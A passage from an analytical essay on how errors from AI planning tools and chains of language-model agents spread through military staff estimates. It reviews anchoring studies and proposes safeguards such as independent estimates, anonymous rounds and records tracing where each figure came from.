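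The briefing agent had no access to the original scenario, so it could not have checked an early error against the sources. If the scenario lists 600 vehicles but the overall agent reads 500, then at 60 miles a day and 2 gallons a mile, it will enter daily fuel use of 60,000 gallons in the running estimate instead of 72,000. With 300,000 gallons in stock, the slides will show five days of fuel, when even on the tool's own assumptions there is only enough for just over four. The briefing agent can check the division, but it can't discover that there are 600 vehicles, because none of the products it reads contains that number.

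The combined agent, which worked from the other agents' products, would be little better able to catch an error. It could notice a contradiction if the first two agents reported the same fact differently. But the intelligence agent read only the base order, the intelligence annex and doctrine, so the combined agent had no second reading of most logistics figures to compare.

An officer who makes slides from other people's running estimates is often in the same position, but can open the annex or ask the logistics section why a brigade of this size needs so little fuel. Suppose both later agents could also consult the sources, and each caught 60 per cent of such errors. If they missed errors independently, 16 per cent would reach the slides. The figure would probably be higher, because all the agents ran on similar models and might misread the same passage in the same way.

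The article does not report whether any wrong number spread through the chain. Its scores measure how closely the AI's products matched the students', so a mistake made by both teams would have counted as a match. Some omissions did reach the AI briefing, which lacked elements such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions, and no later agent added the missing elements. A commander would notice a missing risk assessment more easily than a fuel figure that is 12,000 gallons too low.

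Weist and Kepley also acknowledge the concern that a coherent AI product can hide conflicts that a human staff would bring out by arguing. They think careful human checking deals with this. But a two-person team has fewer people to check the product than a full staff such as the 3rd Mobile Brigade's, where section chiefs caught wrong march times. Part of the time the small team saves is also time that fourteen people would have spent reading the documents.

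### Models that preferred the official figures

An agent that has all the documents may still choose the wrong figure. In *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Last (2026) gave eight language models the file on the Joint Common Missile, a cancelled US programme. The file contained two sets of estimates. The draft programme baseline listed 48 months for development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. An independent group of cost analysts, working from similar past programmes, had estimated 72 to 144 months and $153,000. Last asked each model 30 times to act as programme manager and choose a strategy, a schedule and a cost from fixed options.

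Seven of the eight models chose the baseline's schedule and cost in all 30 runs. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the baseline schedule in nine runs and the baseline cost in eleven. Versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that reason at length before answering did no better than the standard versions. The models almost never picked the independent estimate as a reason for their choices, although it was on the list of possible reasons. An officer who read only a model's answer and reasons would not have learned that a much higher estimate existed.

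Last compared the models with 31 acquisition professionals who had answered the same questions for an earlier study. The professionals were more divided, and they chose the baseline schedule and cost much less often than the models, which did so in over 90 per cent of runs. One of Last's tables shows that 42 per cent of the professionals chose the baseline schedule and 55 per cent the baseline cost, but the statistical tests use 56.7 per cent for both. On strategy, 77 per cent of the professionals wanted to develop the missile in stages, which is how its more successful replacement was later developed. The models chose to develop everything at once in 96 per cent of runs.

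The comparison somewhat favors the professionals because they had discussed critical thinking and the benefits of developing weapons in stages before answering, while the models had no such preparation. The original missile was never finished, so nobody knows what it would have cost or how long it would have taken.

Last describes the models' behaviour as anchoring, because the baseline figures came first in the file. But the study never put the independent estimate first or changed the baseline numbers, so it can't show that the order mattered. The models may have preferred the baseline because it was the official plan and they had been given the role of the programme's manager. Last also suggests that they followed the majority of the documents, since the baseline fitted the requirements and the budget while no other document supported the higher estimate. Researchers could separate these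 explanations by reversing the order in some runs and adding a second independent estimate in others.

Whatever its cause, this uniformity limits what a staff can learn by checking one model against another. Someone who consulted all seven models would have received the same schedule and cost seven times, and running each model 30 times would have added nothing. By Last's measure, the professionals' choices of strategy were 97 per cent as varied as they could have been, and the models' only about 15 per cent. A commander can see from disagreement among people that a question is open, even if it doesn't make them right. All eight models predate the current generation, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

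### Agents that could see the thermometer

Language models do not always pass on a shared error. Salahshour and colleagues repeated their temperature experiment with agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. The agents saw the same thermometer as the human participants, and the estimates they exchanged again contained either no errors, separate errors or shared errors.

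Like people, the agents became less confident in every version of the test when the estimates they saw contained errors. But they did not develop the human groups' tendency to agree on a wrong temperature. GPT-4o-mini made almost no errors in most conditions, while GPT-3.5-turbo was more easily misled. With its randomness setting at zero, GPT-3.5-turbo was less accurate when it saw altered estimates, and errors on the shared record did more harm than separate ones. At one, the two kinds of error did equal harm.

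People and agents differed before they saw anyone else's estimate. People's first guesses were 14 to 18 degrees too low on average, whereas at least 96 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's were within one degree of the thermometer reading. An agent that simply reports the reading has no initial bias for the group to reinforce. But this can't fully explain the difference in accuracy. At the higher randomness setting, GPT-3.5-turbo's first answers were 18 to 24 degrees too low on average, because a minority were far off, yet it was still much more accurate than people over the whole task.

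The agents could also read the correct temperature in every round, so they could recover from their neighbours' errors, which the college's briefing agent had no way to do. Salahshour and colleagues cite other recent work in which language-model agents changed their answers in response to persuasion or to other agents. Their own result is stronger evidence that agents can resist a wrong shared number when they have reliable information than that they will resist it in a chain where each agent reads only the previous one's product.

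Access to the evidence isn't enough either. In the missile study, the models had the independent estimate in their instructions, and seven of them never chose it. A thermometer gives one reading to copy, whereas the missile file contained two conflicting estimates and the models had to choose between them. Staff work involves both kinds of task. Finding the number of vehicles in an annex only requires copying a figure, but deciding whether the brigade will burn 2 or 2.8 gallons a mile requires choosing between estimates. An agent making that choice might well keep whichever figure the higher headquarters has already approved.

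### Following a number through the whole chain

None of these studies tracked a machine estimate from the first figure through the sections' estimates, the briefing, the order and later revisions. The pathology and forecasting experiments ended with one person's answer, and the college's experiment ended with the slides and did not report what happened to individual numbers.

A chain of agents would be easier to study than a human staff, because agents can start again with no memory of the previous attempt. Researchers could run the college's chain many times on the same scenario, giving the overall agent a fuel figure of 60,000 gallons in half of the runs and 140,000 in the other half. If the slides showed medians of 65,000 and 135,000, the anchoring index would be 0.875, meaning the agents had passed on most of the difference. The researchers could also save each agent's output to see where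 any correction took place. They could then give the briefing agent the original documents and run the chain again to see whether that agent used them.

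## Procedures that limit the spread of an early error

A headquarters can't guarantee that a tool's first fuel estimate is right, but it can limit how far an error in it spreads. Each procedure works at a particular step. Asking officers for independent estimates won't change a slide that went out an hour ago. If officers have already moved their own estimates halfway toward the tool's 60,000 gallons, keeping a careful record won't undo that shift.

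| Procedure | When it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officers record their own estimates | Before they see the machine estimate | Experiments, mostly with people working alone |
| A second officer settles disagreements between the first officer and the tool | Before either officer sees the machine estimate | Calculated from the data of earlier experiments |
| Officers reveal their estimates together | At the start of a discussion | Studies of software estimates that did not test anchoring |
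| Officers revise their estimates anonymously, in rounds | During a discussion | Some gains in accuracy, for unclear reasons |
| The record shows where each number came from and what uses it | After a number enters the record | Partly required in US intelligence work; otherwise a recommendation |
| Version control and named validators | Before a product goes out | A recommendation from officers who used AI |

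### Estimating before seeing the machine's number

Officers could write down their own figures before the tool displays one. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) tested this order with ordinary advice in *Pushing away from representative advice*. People guessed the age of someone in a photograph and saw a suggested age either before or after their first guess. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one experiment with 1,232 people, in which some suggestions were far off, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw these suggestions first stayed too close to them, and those who guessed first were more accurate. Guessing first helped even when the advice was good, because people who saw a good suggestion first tended to move away from it. But people did better with advice in either order than with none, so a staff with no time for its own estimate may still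 do better with a decent tool than without one.

The benefit of judging before seeing the machine's answer may not last once people see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in a third of cases. When it was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right, against 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen its answer. Those who judged first then saw the wrong answer and could confirm or change their own. After this, only 43.2 per cent were right, which was not reliably better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group when the AI's answer was in front of them. Only ten of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's answer, while 32 chose "medium", between the AI's answer and the right one. In a second experiment, with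 260 people, those who judged first again gave better initial answers, but they did no better than the other group once they had seen the AI's answer.

A staff therefore has to ask officers for their own estimates before they see the machine's, and keep those estimates on file. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who had already made their own forecasts still gave a single adviser's number a weight of 0.55 to 0.65. With the same weighting, an officer who wrote down 100,000 gallons and then saw a machine estimate of 60,000 would report between 74,000 and 78,000. If the original estimate is still on file, a chief of staff can see how far the officer moved and ask why.

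An officer should sometimes revise an estimate toward the machine's. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged cases of throat disease unaided and then, in a later round, with an AI model's answer. When the model was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 10.6 per cent of assessments, and when it was right, they corrected a wrong one in 17.5 per cent. Over all 800 assessments, they corrected 99 mistakes and made 43 new ones.

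Committing to an answer can also make people too reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs, with an AI tool that was more accurate than they were. Eight of them made provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's, then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5 per cent of those on which they disagreed with the AI. The other eleven saw the AI's findings from the start and agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the clearest answers, these eleven were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right, against 94 per cent for those who answered first, and 62 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, against 66 per cent. The two groups had almost the same overall accuracy and took almost the same time, though a study of 19 people could have detected only a large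 difference.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that a headquarters could copy, in which the software hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a wrong human estimate. An officer's own number can become the anchor, as Yaniv (2012) suggests that people who already hold an opinion weigh other people's advice in a biased way.

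Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a method that asks nobody to weigh the machine's answer. A person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they don't, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote between two people and a machine. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

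chance of a right decision = h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

With h at 0.7 and a at 0.8, this is about 0.83, which is better than the person or the machine alone. When Berger and colleagues applied the rule to more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who were shown the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. The researchers combined judgments that people had made separately, so no participants actually worked this way. The method needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the brigade will burn more than 75,000 gallons a day, and a second officer for the 20 to 49 per cent of cases in which the first disagrees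 with the machine.

### What it costs, and whether officers would do it

Independent work takes time, and a staff under pressure has little to spare. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing medicine for an imaginary alien. With timers on the screen, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation took 55 seconds a puzzle, against 41 for those who saw it first. Those who answered first relied less on wrong recommendations (a rate of 0.44 against 0.59) but were not clearly more accurate. Without timers, the order made no clear difference to speed, reliance or accuracy.

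Whether a staff should consult the tool before or after working alone may depend on the deadline. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 393 people read documents about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay justifying a decision. With ten minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With thirty, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Writing an essay differs from estimating fuel, but the result suggests that a staff with an hour to plan should probably look at the tool first, while one with a day can start without it.

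The 3rd Mobile Brigade took roughly 23 hours over each order, according to a Modern War Institute article written by officers. The brigade could have spared ten minutes to estimate fuel use without the machine, but it could not have done this for every figure in the plan. Such estimates are most worthwhile for figures near a limit, such as daily fuel use, which had a threshold of 75,000 gallons.

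Some officers would still copy the machine's estimate. Software can hide the figure until an officer enters an estimate, but the officer may have seen it on another screen or in the higher headquarters' order, or may enter any number just to reveal it. Asking officers for their working as well as their answer makes both harder. An officer who has copied 60,000 then has to supply a number of vehicles, a distance and a rate per mile, and a colleague can check the vehicle count against a list.

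Even among people who follow these procedures honestly, some may benefit more than others. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that design features that push people to think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI, but mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought. Officers who are most tempted to copy the tool's estimate may therefore benefit least from these procedures.

### Revealing estimates at the same time

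An officer who has made an independent estimate can still bias everyone else's by mentioning it. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people asking for a numerical opinion included a number of their own 20 to 50 per cent of the time. The journal's summary (OBHDP, 2024) gives the example of asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People did this more when they wanted to look capable, as a junior officer speaking to a senior one might. Including a number did make them look more capable, but the answers then shared the asker's error, so averaging them helped less.

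In a later paper, *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who had thought harder about a decision beforehand were more likely to anchor their advisers. Estimating first could therefore make this problem worse. A logistics officer who has already estimated 70,000 gallons should ask a battalion how much it used yesterday rather than whether 70,000 sounds right.

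In planning poker, a procedure for software teams that James Grenning introduced in 2002, each member privately chooses a card showing how much work they think a task will take. Everyone turns their cards over together, and then they discuss the differences. This removes the first speaker's advantage. If a military staff used it, an officer who had copied the tool's estimate of 60,000 couldn't pull the others towards it before they had chosen their own.

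The evidence that planning poker improves estimates is mixed. *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, by Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, reports on a software project that used it for half the tasks. The groups' agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the members' individual estimates for the same tasks, so the discussion helped. However, individual experts were about as accurate on the project's other tasks. Mahnič and Hovelja (2012) compared ten student teams with a group of experts and found that planning poker made inexperienced developers even more over-optimistic but could improve the estimates of motivated professionals. An inexperienced logistics section using it might therefore settle on a lower fuel figure than its members began with.

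These studies measured accuracy and optimism but not anchoring, which would have required showing some teams a high number first and others a low one. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review, notes that practitioners proposed planning poker to prevent anchoring on the first estimate, but that research on groups estimating from several anchors has had mixed results.

### Anonymous rounds, and why they may come too late

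The Delphi method replaces the meeting with anonymous estimates. A facilitator collects them, sends the group a summary such as the median, and asks for revisions, usually more than once. Because the estimates are anonymous, a captain can disagree with a colonel without either knowing it. In early trials, the procedure made group estimates more accurate. How far people moved depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median, which suggests they were doing more than conforming. But a blog summary of a review, *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), mentions a study in which panelists changed their estimates to fit the group without really agreeing with it. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* reports that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the method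 help.

Delphi is also slow. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, people in a meeting can reach a forecast in hours or even minutes, which is almost impossible with Delphi. A quicker version lets people talk between anonymous estimates, but the loudest person may then sway the rest.

Planning poker and Delphi can do little about a number that everyone saw beforehand. Suppose five officers have seen the tool's 60,000 and privately arrive at 70,000, 80,000, 80,000, 80,000 and 100,000. In planning poker, the officer with 100,000 looks mistaken when the cards are turned over. In Delphi, that officer learns that the median is 80,000 and may move towards it. The group then agrees more closely without becoming more accurate. This result is to be expected if an anchor works through people's early preferences, as *The anchoring-bias in groups* found.

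Repeating an estimate doesn't help on its own. *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which strong anchoring persisted even when people estimated the same task's duration repeatedly. A chief of staff who can no longer collect private estimates might do better to ask an officer who has not seen the tool's number, or to make each section justify how it reached its figure. Accountability for the process did weaken anchoring in groups.

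### Tracing the 60,000-gallon figure

Officers can correct a recorded number everywhere it appears only if they know where it has been used. A useful entry for the fuel figure might read: "60,000 gallons a day. Planning tool, using the peacetime consumption table. Tuesday, 0600. Assumes 500 vehicles, 60 miles, roads. Range 40,000 to 110,000. Used in: tanker loads, days of supply, operations estimate." Anyone who uses the figure elsewhere adds that use to the list at the end.

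Suppose that at 1400 the staff replaces 60,000 with 100,000. What should happen to each later entry depends on how its author used the old number:

| Entry | Link to the 60,000 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tanker loads a day | Calculated from it | Recalculate: 40 loads |
| 8 tankers to spare | Calculated from the loads | Recalculate: 8 short, so recall any on loan |
| 5 days of supply | Calculated from it | Recalculate: 3 days |
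| "Fuel: 5 days" on a slide | Copied from days of supply | Replace it and tell those who saw it |
| Operations section's 80,000 | Adjusted from it | Make a new estimate |
| Logistics section's 80,000, first worked out as 100,000 | Reworked to be closer to it | Restore the first result and review the changes |
| Each battalion's percentage share | None, if the tool was equally wrong for all | Keep the percentages and recalculate the gallons |

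A calculated entry is out of date if its time is earlier than the last change to anything it depends on. Officers or software should recalculate each out-of-date entry only after updating the entries it depends on, because recalculating the spare tankers before the loads would repeat the old error.

A person needs to revise the adjusted entries. Raising the operations section's 80,000 in the same proportion as the tool's figure would give about 133,000, which is far too high because the officers had already corrected half the error.

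If the mistake lies in an assumption, the staff have to check every entry that lists that assumption, not only the figures calculated from the first estimate. For example, the estimate that the operation will last three days may also rest on the assumption of road movement, even though nobody calculated it from the 60,000.

The same trail shows which figures are independent of the tool's. The supply planners' loads and the slide both come from the tool, so they add no support to its figure. The operations section's 80,000 is partly independent, but the record can't show to what extent. The logistics section's original 100,000 counts as a separate estimate if the officers wrote it down before seeing the tool's and used a different consumption table. The battalions' reports of fuel drawn are independent of both. The commander would then have three independent sources, two of which support 100,000,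 even though the sections had at first seemed to agree on a low figure.

### Sourcing rules, version control and validators

US Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, both from 2007, already require analysts to cite the reporting behind an assessment, describe its quality, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. With rules like these, a reader of the Iraq estimate should have been able to trace its claim of a growing chemical stockpile back to a tanker truck. But citations only lead from an assessment back to its sources. If someone later learns that the truck was there in case of fire, the original report on the truck doesn't list the assessments that relied on that report.

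Version control shows officers which copy of a product is current and what has changed, so a battalion is less likely to plan from an outdated order. But staff can still copy an incorrect fuel figure from the old order into the new one.

A Modern War Institute article by brigade officers recommends version control, a "single source of truth" and a named validator for each class of product. Based on one rotation, the officers judge that a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. Naming a validator makes someone responsible for questioning the machine's output, but a fuel figure passes through several classes of product. The validator for slides may confirm that the slide matches the running estimate, and the validator for orders may confirm that the order matches the slide, without either checking whether the brigade is actually going by road. For the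 few numbers on which the plan depends, it would be safer to make someone responsible for each number wherever it appears.

A single authoritative record has the same weakness on a larger scale. Staffs need one, because if supply plans for 60,000 gallons and operations plans for 100,000, the tankers will be in the wrong place. But a consistent figure can still be wrong, and the thermometer experiment showed that errors on a shared record cancel poorly. The record could keep one official figure and show the unaided estimates beside it, as in "60,000, tool, official; 100,000, logistics, before seeing the tool." Every section would still plan on the same number, but anyone who looked it up would see that the fuel specialists had disagreed. A tired officer might not read past the official figure, however.
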